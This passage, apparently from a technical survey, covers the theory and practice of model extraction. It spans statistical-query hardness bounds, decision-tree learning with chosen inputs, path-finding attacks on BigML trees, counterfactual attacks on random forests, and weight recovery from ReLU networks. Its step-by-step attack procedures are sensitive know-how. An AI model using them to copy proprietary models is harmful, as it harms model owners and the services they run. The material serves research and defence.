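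An attacker gains nothing useful from such a small advantage. Deep random ReLU networks may still be exponentially hard to copy well, and the experiments suggest that they are hard to copy in practice. But the argument for sign networks does not apply to ReLU networks of polynomial width, and the proof by Agarwal and colleagues does not settle whether they are exponentially hard to copy well.

### How deep is deep enough

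A lower bound of exp(ah), for some constant a, grows faster than any polynomial in n only if the depth h grows faster than log n. If h is b·log n, the bound is nᵃᵇ, which is polynomial. For a random sign network on 224 × 224 colour images, the number of input values n is 150,528, and (π/2)ʰ reaches n at a depth of about 26 and n² at about 53.

Random networks can be learnable when their depth stays constant as n grows. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi proved in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) that stochastic gradient descent learns most of them to any constant error in polynomial time. Their theorem covers inputs of a fixed length and activation functions without jumps, such as ReLU but not sign. They replace each activation function with a polynomial and show that the resulting network is close to the original on average and is itself a polynomial that standard methods can learn.

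This result removes a theoretical barrier but doesn't provide a practical attack. For a network of depth 2, an error of 0.1 and an activation function with slope at most 1, the general bound is the size of the network raised to a power above one million. The bound is much better for some smooth activation functions, but it still grows slightly faster than a polynomial as the error shrinks.

In this theorem, the input distribution is fixed before the random weights are drawn. Daniely and Vardi considered the reverse order, in which an adversary sees the weights and then chooses the distribution. Most random depth-2 networks are then hard for every efficient algorithm to learn, not only for SQ algorithms. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish satisfiable logical formulas of a certain type from random ones. In extraction, this would correspond to judging the copy on inputs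 chosen to be as difficult as possible by someone who knows the victim's weights. Fidelity on ordinary photographs is a different and possibly much easier goal.

### Exponentially many samples?

Jagielski and colleagues write that SQ-type extraction of a random network of depth h needs "exp(O(h)) samples". But the theorem bounds a combination of queries, tolerance and advantage, and the number of samples depends on how the algorithm trades these off.

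An algorithm that makes exponentially many statistical queries at a moderate tolerance would take far too long to run, but it may need few answers from the victim. With unlimited computing time, an attacker could try every possible network. A sign network with 512 inputs, 512 units per layer and 20 layers has about 5.2 million weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, a standard counting argument shows that about 1.2 billion labelled examples are enough to reach an error of 10%. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to depth rather than exponentially.

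Deeper networks do seem to require more data per layer. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) calculates how well the best possible learner can do with a given number of examples, for targets with up to three hidden layers. Recovering the weights of deeper targets takes more examples per layer, and the layers nearest the output are the hardest to recover. Part of the difficulty of learning deep networks therefore comes from having too little information, and would remain even for learners outside the SQ model.

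The phrase from Jagielski and colleagues is more accurate for attacks that make a limited number of queries. If k is polynomial and the attacker wants a good copy, the tolerance has to be exponentially small, and estimating averages that precisely normally takes exponentially many examples. Gradient descent is one of these attacks to the extent that it behaves like an SQ algorithm, though small batches and repeated examples call that into question. But the bound matters only for very deep networks. For the inequality to imply that a training run of 10¹² queries needs a billion examples, the victim would need about 109 layers of sign units, again with ε = (2/π)ʰ.

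### Random networks as a model of real victims

The theorem also assumes that the victim returns only +1 or −1. An attacker who sees scores may beat the theorem's bound, because correlational queries don't capture everything that can be learned from scores.

The proof assumes a fixed input distribution, but it also works if the learner picks a new distribution for each query, provided that each one spreads over so many inputs that two draws almost never coincide. Extended statistical queries alone would therefore not make a deep random sign network easy to learn. The proof fails when a distribution is concentrated on a few inputs, because a query can then reveal individual labels, which real attackers can obtain.

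The assumption of random weights is the hardest to defend, since training usually makes a victim different from a random network. Some networks are also much harder to learn than others. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) describes "easy" teachers that a student of the same width can learn and "hard" ones that students twice as wide rarely match.

Theory also suggests that trained victims differ from random deep networks. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that SQ algorithms can efficiently learn a class of functions only if kernel methods, much simpler models that fit a linear function to a fixed set of features, already do slightly better than guessing on it. Sufficiently deep random sign networks don't meet this condition, but the victim's task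 must meet it if the owner trained the victim with a method that behaves like an SQ algorithm.

The victim's mistakes could still be as hard to predict as the output of a random network. Jagielski and colleagues mention the theorem again when they report that copies of a trained classifier disagree with the original on some inputs, but they trace those disagreements to randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. That randomness would limit fidelity even if SQ algorithms could easily learn the victim.

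## Decision trees: what changes when the attacker picks the inputs

The lower bounds for parities and deep random networks assume a fixed input distribution, but an extraction attacker can send the victim any input. The attacker can therefore learn a parity exactly from n inputs, each with a single 1 at a different position, because the label is −1 exactly when that position belongs to the target's set.

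Choosing inputs also lets the attacker recover a parity despite the noise that makes Gaussian elimination fail. The attacker takes a random input, flips bit i and compares the two labels. Without noise, they differ exactly when position i belongs to the set. If each label is wrong with probability 25%, independently of the others, the comparison is still right 62.5% of the time. A majority vote over about 250 random pairs determines whether one position belongs to the set, so a parity on 60 bits takes about 30,000 inputs.

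### Small trees that compute parities

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, and each answer determines which bit it tests next. Every path ends in a leaf that holds a label. A tree can compute the parity of k bits by testing all of them on every path. This takes 2ᵏ leaves, which is only n when k = log₂ n.

For n = 1,024, such a tree tests ten bits, and there are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose them. The resulting parities are uncorrelated under uniform inputs, so the SQ dimension of trees with 1,024 leaves is at least 3.3 × 10²³. At a tolerance of 0.001, an SQ algorithm needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ queries. In general, there are at least (n/log n)^(log n) of these parities, a number that grows faster than any polynomial. Blum and colleagues concluded that efficient SQ algorithms cannot do even slightly better than guessing on small decision trees.

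The same bound applies to DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs, such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and not x₄)". Any decision tree can be written as a DNF formula with one AND for each leaf labelled +1.

Trees are still much easier than parities on all n bits. Under uniform inputs, an SQ algorithm can learn a tree with s leaves to error ε by checking every set of up to about log₂(s/ε) bits. The number of these sets grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

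### The Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm

In 1993, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published a polynomial-time algorithm that learns decision trees from chosen inputs, with error measured under the uniform distribution. It works with Fourier coefficients. For a set S of positions, let χ_S be the parity of those positions. The coefficient

f̂(S) = E[f(x)·χ_S(x)]

is the correlation between the target f and that parity. Adding up f̂(S)·χ_S over all 2ⁿ sets gives back f. For a function with values ±1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 1/θ² of them can have a size of θ or more.

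A tree with s leaves can be approximated using only its large coefficients. For a leaf at depth d, the function that equals 1 on inputs that reach the leaf and 0 elsewhere has 2ᵈ non-zero coefficients of size 2⁻ᵈ, so their absolute values add up to 1. The tree is a sum of s such functions with plus or minus signs, so the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most s. The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* use this bound to justify dropping every coefficient smaller than ε/s. The squares of the dropped coefficients add up to at most (ε/s)·s = ε, and at most s²/ε coefficients remain. The sign of the remaining sum then differs from the tree's output on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.

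The hard part is finding these coefficients among 2ⁿ candidates. The algorithm writes each set as a string of n bits, with a 1 for every position in the set. For a given prefix, it estimates the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets whose strings begin with that prefix. If the sum is below θ², it discards all those sets. Otherwise it extends the prefix by 0 and by 1 and tests both.

Consider a tree on four bits that first tests bit 2. If bit 2 is 0, the label depends on bit 3, and otherwise on bit 4, with 0 giving +1 and 1 giving −1. Written as parities, the tree is

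½χ_{3} + ½χ_{2,3} + ½χ_{4} − ½χ_{2,4}.

With θ = ½, the search proceeds as follows:

| Round | Prefixes that survive | Prefixes that the search discards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (total 1) | 1 (total 0) |
| 2 | 00, 01 (½ each) | none |
| 3 | 000, 001, 010, 011 (¼ each) | none |
| 4 | 0001, 0010, 0101, 0110 (¼ each) | 0000, 0011, 0100, 0111 (0 each) |

The first round eliminates all eight sets that contain bit 1, which the tree never tests. Four sets remain after the last round: {4}, {3}, {2,4} and {2,3}.

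To estimate the total for a prefix of length k, the learner draws pairs of inputs that share their last n − k bits but have independent random bits in the first k positions. For each pair, it multiplies together the two labels and the two values of the parity that the prefix describes. The average of this product is the total. For the prefix 1, the two inputs can differ only in bit 1, so the tree gives them the same label. The product is +1 when their first bits agree and −1 when they differ, so it averages to 0. Random examples do not supply such pairs, because two random 1,024-bit inputs practically never share their last 1,000 bits.

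On four bits, the search makes 16 estimates, as many as there are sets. It saves work on longer inputs, because only about 1/θ² prefixes can survive each round. For the parity of ten bits out of 1,024, one prefix survives each round, so the search needs 2,048 estimates instead of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ queries. The search also works on functions that are not trees. As Blum and colleagues put it, the algorithm treats the target as a black box.

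### Averages over distributions that the learner picks

The Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm relies on averages over pairs of inputs, so *Learning by extended statistical queries and its relation to PAC learning* (1995) rewrote it with queries about two examples at once. Bshouty and Feldman found a way to use one example at a time. In their extended statistical queries, the learner picks the distribution for each average, but the input bits must be independent, and each must be 1 with probability ρ, ½ or 1 − ρ, for some constant ρ between 0 and ½.

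The ten-bit parity shows why this helps. If every bit is 1 with probability 0.1, the average label is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. Changing one bit's probability to ½ reduces the average to 0 if the bit belongs to the parity and has no effect otherwise. With 1,024 bits, the attacker can therefore identify the function using 1,025 extended queries at a tolerance of 0.05.

In a tree with several large coefficients, their contributions to such an average could cancel. Randomness prevents this. For a prefix of length k, the learner makes the first k bits uniform and chooses ρ or 1 − ρ at random for each later bit. It queries the average of the label times the parity that the prefix describes, then repeats this with new random choices and averages the squares of the answers. The cross terms cancel, which leaves the sum of

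f̂(S)² · (1 − 2ρ)^(2b)

over all sets S that begin with the prefix, where b is the number of positions in S after the prefix. This is the total from the Kushilevitz–Mansour search, except that sets with many later positions count for less.

Bshouty and Feldman's search therefore finds large coefficients only for sets of fewer than c·log n positions, for a constant c. That is enough for small trees, because each leaf deeper than log₂(s/ε) receives less than a fraction ε/s of uniform inputs, so ignoring all such leaves adds at most ε to the error.

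An algorithm can also learn DNF formulas from extended queries. Blum and colleagues had shown that a formula with s ANDs is either false on at least two thirds of inputs or has a correlation of at least 1/(3s) with some parity of at most log₂(3s) bits. Either case gives a hypothesis slightly better than guessing. Bshouty and Feldman combined many such hypotheses by boosting, which focuses each new hypothesis on the inputs that earlier ones got wrong. *Learning DNF Expressions from Fourier Spectrum* (2012) gave a simpler algorithm that uses only the large Fourier coefficients that involve few bits.

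The learner still cannot learn long parities from averages. For a parity of 512 bits and ρ = 0.1, the average label is about 10⁻⁵⁰, far below any usable tolerance, even though 1,024 chosen inputs would reveal the function. This limit depends on restricting the learner to a constant ρ, because a learner that could put all the probability on one input would get that input's label from a single average.

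In return, Bshouty and Feldman's method tolerates noise, because a learner can estimate the averages from chosen inputs even if some labels are wrong and stay wrong when it repeats the input. With some changes, the method also learns decision trees when the oracle flips each input bit with a constant probability before labelling and also gives some wrong labels. For DNF formulas under this combined noise, it guarantees accuracy only slightly better than guessing.

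An attack can therefore use only averages and still avoid a bound that assumes a fixed input distribution. Jagielski and colleagues did not mention this possibility. Whether such an attack works depends on the victim model, because deep random sign networks stay hard to learn under any distribution that spreads over enough inputs.

The attacker may not need to choose the inputs. If the victim's ordinary inputs have bits that are 1 with probability 0.1, the ten-bit parity has a correlation of 0.134 with each of its own bits and 0.086 with every other bit. Ordinary statistical queries with a tolerance of 0.02 can distinguish these two values. *Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (2009) shows that random examples are enough to learn DNF formulas under typical distributions with independent bits. The uniform distribution is an unusually hard case because its symmetry makes these correlations zero.

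### When the victim is not a tree

An attacker may also want to fit a decision tree to some other kind of model. This is agnostic learning, in which the labels can come from any function and the learner must do about as well as the best tree, or the best member of whatever class it uses. Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proved that if the learner must succeed under every input distribution, any class that is agnostically learnable with chosen inputs is also agnostically learnable without them. Roughly, this is because the labels may be pure noise on inputs that the distribution never produces, so the learner cannot rely on those labels.

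Most attackers care about only one input distribution, and choosing the inputs can make learning easier in that case. Under the uniform distribution, Feldman found a class that is agnostically learnable with chosen inputs but computationally hard to learn from random examples, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). In 2008, Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and Adam Klivans published an efficient algorithm that uses chosen inputs to agnostically learn decision trees under the uniform distribution.

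### Extracting commercial decision trees

The Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm assumes binary inputs and labels. Commercial trees also split on numbers, such as age or income, and often have more than two classes. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, therefore designed a path-finding attack that recovers such trees directly:

1. Send a random input and record the label and confidence score. Together, these often identify the leaf.
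2. Change one feature at a time. For a number, use binary search to find the thresholds where the response changes. For a category, try every value.
3. Record the conditions for staying in that leaf, then repeat the process from inputs that led to new leaves.

A second version of the attack uses incomplete inputs. If a feature is missing, the online service BigML stops at the node that tests that feature and returns the node's response. The attacker can therefore start with an empty input and recover the tree from the root down.

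Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions on eight public trees from BigML. The table gives the number of inputs for four of them, with the copy's agreement on test data in brackets.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct leaf responses | Complete inputs only | Incomplete inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 (100%) | 1,150 (100%) |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 (92.45%) | 4,013 (100%) |
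| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 (87.20%) | 21,808 (99.70%) |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 (100%) | 29,609 (100%) |

The attack can miss a split when the leaves on both sides return the same response, which explains the failures on trees with few distinct responses. The copy of the Email Spam tree that matched the original on 87.20% of test data also matched it on every uniformly random input the researchers tried, so its errors lay in regions where real emails fall but random inputs rarely do.

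Copying the German Credit tree from BigML's live service took 1,150 inputs and less than 11 minutes. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) puts path-finding at 66 to 317 inputs per parameter, or 44 to 91 with incomplete inputs, and ranks it the least efficient of the attacks compared.

Path-finding is not an SQ algorithm, because it checks whether individual responses are exactly equal. This check also makes it fragile, so rounding the confidence scores to three or four decimal places severely weakened it on most of the classification trees. Tramèr and colleagues did not test trees that return only labels. They expected that training a new tree on the victim's answers would work poorly, because standard training is greedy. Greedy training picks the split that gives the most immediate improvement, and no first split helps when the target is a parity under uniform inputs.

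Some recent attacks get the missing information from the hardware instead. *TrEEStealer* (2026) copies trees that run inside a protected enclave by using side channels, which are traces that a computation leaves in the processor. Its copies were perfect in every test. *BarkBeetle* (2025) extracts trees by deliberately causing hardware faults.

### Exact copies of random forests

A random forest combines the predictions of many trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy such ensembles exactly, although Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that they would resist extraction better than single trees. The attack needs a victim that returns counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with a different prediction for any input. A lender might provide these to tell rejected applicants what would have changed the decision.

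The attacker starts with a box containing all possible inputs and queries its centre. Suppose the inputs are points in a unit square and the nearest counterfactual to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4). The model must then have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature, so the attacker cuts the box there and repeats the process on both parts. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label. When no boxes remain to be searched, the copy is provably equivalent to the victim.

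On forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the attack needed an average of 74 queries for 5 trees with 487 nodes in total, and 130 queries for 100 trees with 6,855 nodes. Khouna and colleagues attribute this slow growth to redundancy, since a much smaller tree can often represent a large forest exactly. The dataset also has only five features, which limits how complicated the forest can be. Learning-based extraction, which trained forests on the answers to 3,000 queries, reached 98% to 100% fidelity on the same victims, but without a proof of equivalence.

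These query counts are not directly comparable with those for path-finding, because a counterfactual contains far more information than a label. It guarantees that no closer input has a different prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites a result that a single counterfactual can reveal all the parameters of a linear classifier if the service uses Euclidean distance. The attack on forests also needs exact nearest counterfactuals within any box the attacker specifies. Khouna and colleagues computed these with an optimisation solver, but a real service may offer only approximate ones.

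Even with exact counterfactuals, the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with three thresholds each divide the input space into 4¹⁰, or about a million, boxes. Khouna and colleagues' formula then gives an upper bound of 2.1 million queries, whereas an attacker who already knew the tree could confirm it with 61. They prove that no method that repeatedly divides the input space in this way can guarantee a better ratio between the two query counts.

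## ReLU networks: recovering the weights directly

Path-finding copies a decision tree by locating the thresholds where its output changes. A similar idea works on networks of ReLU units, whose output changes slope at particular inputs. An attacker can calculate the weights from the position and size of each change in slope, without training a copy. Jagielski and colleagues built a practical version of this attack for networks with one hidden layer. Smitha Milli and colleagues had earlier described a theoretical version for models that also return gradients.

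### A network with one input and two units

Suppose the victim computes

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(4 − x).

The first unit is active, meaning that its output is above 0, when x is greater than 1. The second is active when x is less than 4. The graph of f therefore consists of three straight pieces:

| Range of x | Active units | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Second | 8 − 2x | −2 |
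| 1 to 4 | Both | 5 + x | 1 |
| Above 4 | First | 3x − 3 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the values of f. To find a kink, the attacker measures the value and slope at two inputs, say 0 and 3, using two nearby queries for each slope. These measurements give the lines 8 − 2x and 5 + x, which cross at x = 1, where both equal 6. A query at x = 1 returns 6, which confirms the kink. If the attacker starts from 0 and 5 instead, the lines cross at x = 2.2, where both equal 3.6, but the victim returns 7.2. There must be more than one kink in between, so the attacker splits the interval and tries again.

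The slope rises by 3 at x = 1 and by 2 at x = 4. Each rise equals a unit's outgoing weight times the absolute value of its incoming weight. The attacker cannot separate the two factors but doesn't need to, because 3·ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(3x − 3) are the same function.

The rise also doesn't show on which side of the kink the unit is active, since the slopes of 3·ReLU(x − 1) and 3·ReLU(1 − x) both increase by 3 at x = 1. The slope on the far left does show this, because only units that are active on the left contribute to it. That slope is −2, so the unit with the kink at 4 must be active on the left and the other one on the right. One more query confirms that f has no added constant.

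### Many inputs

In a network with d inputs, hidden unit i computes ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i), and the output layer multiplies the result by a weight a_i. The kink is now a flat boundary that runs through the whole input space. Suppose the attacker has found a point x on this boundary, and let e_j be the vector with a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. For a small step ε,

f(x + εe_j) + f(x − εe_j) − 2f(x) = ε·a_i·|w_ij|.

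All other units cancel out because they are linear near x. Repeating this for every input coordinate gives the relative sizes of the unit's weights. To find their relative signs, the attacker steps along two coordinates at once. If the two weights have sizes 2 and 3, the combined step gives 5 when their signs agree and 1 when they differ.

The sign of each hidden unit's weight vector is still unknown, because w_i and −w_i produce the same boundary. Jagielski and colleagues assume that the network has fewer hidden units than inputs. The attacker can then find an input at which every hidden unit receives 0, and raise or lower what a single unit receives. The output changes only in the direction that activates the unit, which reveals the sign. The attacker then finds the output layer's weights by solving a system of linear equations.

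The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights. In the experiments it was about 12 per parameter.

### Why averages are not enough

The attack by Jagielski and colleagues compares the network's slopes on either side of a single kink. It is not an SQ algorithm, because an SQ algorithm uses only averages over the whole input distribution, which mix the slopes of many regions.

An extended statistical query concentrated on a single input would avoid the mixing, but its answer could still be off by the tolerance. In the example, steps of 0.01 around the kink at x = 1 give the outputs 6.02, 6 and 6.01, and the formula above gives 0.03. If each output may be wrong by 0.001, the result may be wrong by 0.004, so the kink is still detectable. With steps of 0.0001, the kink contributes only 0.0003, which the same errors can hide. Large networks require small steps because longer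 ones would cross the kinks of other units.

### Results for one hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the victim on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, the attack took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed on two images.

The remaining errors came from mistakes in about one in 10,000 slope measurements. A single wrong weight also makes the unit's bias wrong, which affects every input. The researchers therefore kept the recovered first-layer weights fixed and used gradient descent to correct the biases and fit the output layer. This raised the agreement of their worst copy from 80% to 99.75%, and copies of networks with 400,000 parameters reached 99.31%. Gradient descent alone would have to fit far more parameters and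 would be unlikely to find an equivalent network.

Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov refined the attack in 2020. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the refined attack extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using 2^21.5 (about 3 million) queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Carlini and colleagues reported extracting models 2²⁰ (about a million) times more precisely than earlier attacks, with 100 times fewer queries. The gain over the earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues was in precision. That attack used fewer than half as many queries at this size, so the reported saving must be relative to other attacks.

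In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) proved that an attacker who chooses the inputs can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer in polynomial time, even if it has more hidden units than inputs. With high probability, the copy's mean squared error on Gaussian inputs is at most ε, for any chosen ε. This is weaker than functional equivalence, since the copy may be wrong where Gaussian inputs rarely fall.

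The result shows how much the choice of inputs matters, because networks with one hidden layer can approximate the rapidly oscillating cosines that SQ algorithms cannot learn from random Gaussian inputs. Earlier in 2021, Amit Daniely and Elad Granot published an algorithm for networks with one or two hidden layers whose weights meet certain conditions. However, some networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn even from chosen inputs.

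### Deeper networks

Jagielski and colleagues listed three obstacles to extending their attack. The attacker doesn't know which layer a kink comes from and has only indirect control over what deeper units receive, and errors from each layer carry into the next.

The 2020 attack recovers the layers in order. It first calculates a weight vector at each of many kinks. Kinks from the same first-layer unit give proportional vectors wherever they lie, but kinks from the same deeper unit usually don't, because that unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit. Once attackers have the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and move on to the second layer.

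The missing signs were a serious problem because in general the attack had to try all 2ⁿ combinations for a layer of n units. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this would take about two months for a layer of 30 units. A polynomial-time method by Isaac Canales-Martínez and co-authors took 6.5 seconds for the same layer. It nudges the input in the direction that affects one unit most, then in the opposite direction, and compares the changes in the output. The larger change usually comes from the direction that activates the unit. Other units can skew a single test, so the method takes a majority vote over many points.

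Canales-Martínez and co-authors applied this method to a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.2 million parameters. This is the largest network in this line of work, but they recovered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already had the sizes of all the weights.

Foerster and colleagues combined both steps and found that recovering the sizes was now the bottleneck. Their attack recovered a 16,721-parameter digit classifier with two hidden layers in 98 minutes. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, it recovered only six units of the fourth layer and none of the eighth in 36 hours.

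Networks trained on real data were also harder to extract than those trained on random data. With 64 units per layer, recovering the second layer took about 135 seconds for a network trained on random data, but 496 and 4,650 seconds for two digit classifiers that differed only in their training seed. Many units in the digit classifiers are rarely active, so the attacker has trouble finding inputs that reveal their weights.

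Liu and colleagues identified two further reasons why earlier attacks failed in deep layers. Sometimes the available kinks did not provide enough independent equations to determine a unit's weights, and sometimes the attack mistook a deeper unit for one in the target layer. After fixing both problems, they recovered two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each from queries alone. Recovery took under two hours for the network trained on MNIST and about 19.5 hours for the one trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

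The attack recovered more than 99.6% of the weights that affect the output. This figure overstates the attack's success because about 98% of all weights in the CIFAR-10 network belong to the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. A more informative measure is the share of inputs for which the output depends only on recovered weights. It was 73% for the CIFAR-10 network and 75% for the MNIST network.

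Some of the missing weights can't be measured at any kink. The attack can measure the weight from unit A to unit B in the next layer only where B is at its kink and A is active. If A is inactive along B's entire boundary, the attack gets no information about that weight, even though both units may be active elsewhere. One such weight in the MNIST network affected 11% of inputs. On a wider network with 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

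These depths are too small to test the SQ bound for random deep networks. At a tolerance of 0.001, that bound does not limit SQ algorithms on networks with fewer than about 32 layers. Direct recovery avoids the bound in principle, but nobody has yet used it on a network that the bound covers.

### Victims that return only labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can find the boundary between two classes by binary search. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where it crosses the kink of a hidden unit. The attacker can work out the unit's weights from these bends. Each precise measurement now takes many queries because a label carries little information.

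The first label-only attack, from 2024, needed exponential time to find the signs. In 2025, Carlini and co-authors published a polynomial-time method, but their experiments on trained networks used the victim's internal values to find the signs. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) gave the first complete demonstration on trained deep networks. Its method finds the signs by comparing angles between pieces of the boundary that the attacker has already measured, so this step needs no more queries.

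To recover weights that can't be detected at a unit's own kink, they used the kinks of the next layer. Their earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), introduced this technique for units that are active on every input.

The victim networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each and classified digits or pictures of clothing. The attack recovered every unit except those that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of Gaussian noise inputs, but these figures don't measure fidelity on real images.

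The table compares complete attacks. Parameter counts for the deeper networks follow from their layer sizes.

| Attack | Victim returns | Hidden layers | Parameters | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Logits | 1 | 100,000 | 99.98% agreement on test images | 1.2 million |
| The same, with training | Logits | 1 | 400,000 | 99.31% agreement on test images | 4.8 million |
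| Liu and colleagues, MNIST | Logits | 8 | 6,800 | All relevant weights for 75% of inputs | 300 million |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Logits | 8 | 25,000 | All relevant weights for 73% of inputs | 930 million |
| Ito and colleagues, MNIST | Labels | 4 | 13,500 | 98.5% agreement on random inputs | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, MNIST | Labels | 6 | 14,100 | 99.9% agreement on random inputs | 106 billion |

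At 1,000 queries per second, the two label-only attacks would take about two months and more than three years.

### Precision and other requirements

Direct recovery depends on very small differences between outputs. In the two-unit example, a step of 10⁻⁶ around x = 1 produces a signal of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in outputs close to 6. If the victim rounds its outputs to 64-bit floating-point numbers, the error in the signal is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. With 32-bit numbers, the error can reach 10⁻⁶, a third of the signal. With 16-bit numbers, it can reach 0.008, and the signal disappears.

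Errors also grow from layer to layer. Before Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov added a correction step, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. Liu and colleagues still name floating-point error as the main limit on their complete attack. Because the attacks depend on numerical precision, they are also vulnerable to deliberate noise and rounding.

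The attacks in the table assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units, that every unit connects to all units in the next layer, and that the victim accepts any real numbers as input. Liu and colleagues searched inputs with coordinates up to 1,000 in absolute value. A service that accepts only 8-bit images, scaled to values between 0 and 1, allows neither such large values nor steps smaller than 1/255.

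Large commercial models rarely meet these conditions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the attacks do not apply to the networks it targets, which are larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Researchers have begun to relax some assumptions. For example, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) considers convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker does not know.

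### Networks that require exhaustive search

Even with exact logits and a known architecture, no attack can efficiently copy every ReLU network. Jagielski and colleagues proved this with networks that output 0 everywhere except inside one small box. They build the box from bumps. For an interval from a to b, the function

ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − (a + b)/2) + ReLU(x − b)

is 0 outside the interval and rises to (b − a)/2 in the middle. Multiplying it by 2/(b − a) gives a bump of height 1. (The published proof uses half this factor, which would make the whole network 0 everywhere when k is 2 or more.)

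To restrict k coordinates of the input, the network adds up k bumps, subtracts k − 1 and applies one more ReLU. The result is positive only if all k bumps are positive, so every restricted coordinate must lie in the right interval. The first layer has 3k units.

If each input can take p values, a query that returns 0 rules out only one of the pᵏ possible boxes, so the worst case takes about pᵏ queries. For p = 256 and k = 4, that is about 4.3 billion queries for a network with 12 units in its first layer.

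An attacker who tries the boxes in random order needs about 2.1 billion queries on average. Ito and colleagues used more than that on their four-layer victim networks, so the attack is possible at k = 4, though it takes many queries. With k = 8, the network has only 24 units in its first layer, but there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ boxes.

This limit applies to every method that sees only the victim's answers, whether or not it uses statistical queries. It does not contradict the result of Chen and colleagues, because it depends on the final ReLU. In a network with one hidden layer, each kink runs through the whole input space, and a random line will almost certainly cross it. Here the final ReLU hides all the first-layer kinks outside the box. The rarely active units that slowed Foerster and colleagues are a milder version of the same problem.

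Jagielski and colleagues also proved that checking whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even given the weights of both. Unless P = NP, an attacker therefore has no efficient general way to confirm that a copy is exact.

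## Networks with two hidden layers: hardness that survives chosen inputs

The box networks that cannot be recovered directly output 0 almost everywhere, so an attacker can reach high fidelity without finding the box. Some other small ReLU networks are hard to copy even roughly, on ordinary inputs such as independent Gaussian numbers. The earliest proofs covered only networks with one hidden layer and only certain types of statistical query. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) removed the restrictions on query type by adding a second hidden layer. With a few more layers, they extended the hardness result to attackers who choose their inputs.

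### One hidden layer

In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) studied networks that add up an unknown subset of the n inputs and pass the total through a wave-shaped function built from sigmoid units. If two subsets differ in many places, the inputs they don't share shift the total by several wavelengths, so the two networks' outputs are almost unrelated. The number of queries needed to learn such a network grows exponentially with n.

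This bound assumes that each query function changes only gradually as the label changes, and that the oracle may err by as much as an estimate from about s²n examples would, where s is the steepness of the sigmoids. The network has about s√n units. Ignoring constants and logarithms, n = 100 and s = 10 give 100 units and 10,000 examples. The bound does not apply to training with much larger batches.

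Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, dropped both conditions but allowed only correlational queries. One of their networks has four ReLU units and depends on two of the n inputs. It simplifies to

f(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

Reversing the sign of either input reverses the sign of f without changing its size. Two such functions on different pairs of inputs are therefore uncorrelated, for the same reason that two different parities are. With m units, the network depends on log₂ m inputs. A network with 1,024 units therefore depends on 10 inputs, and there are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose those 10 from 100.

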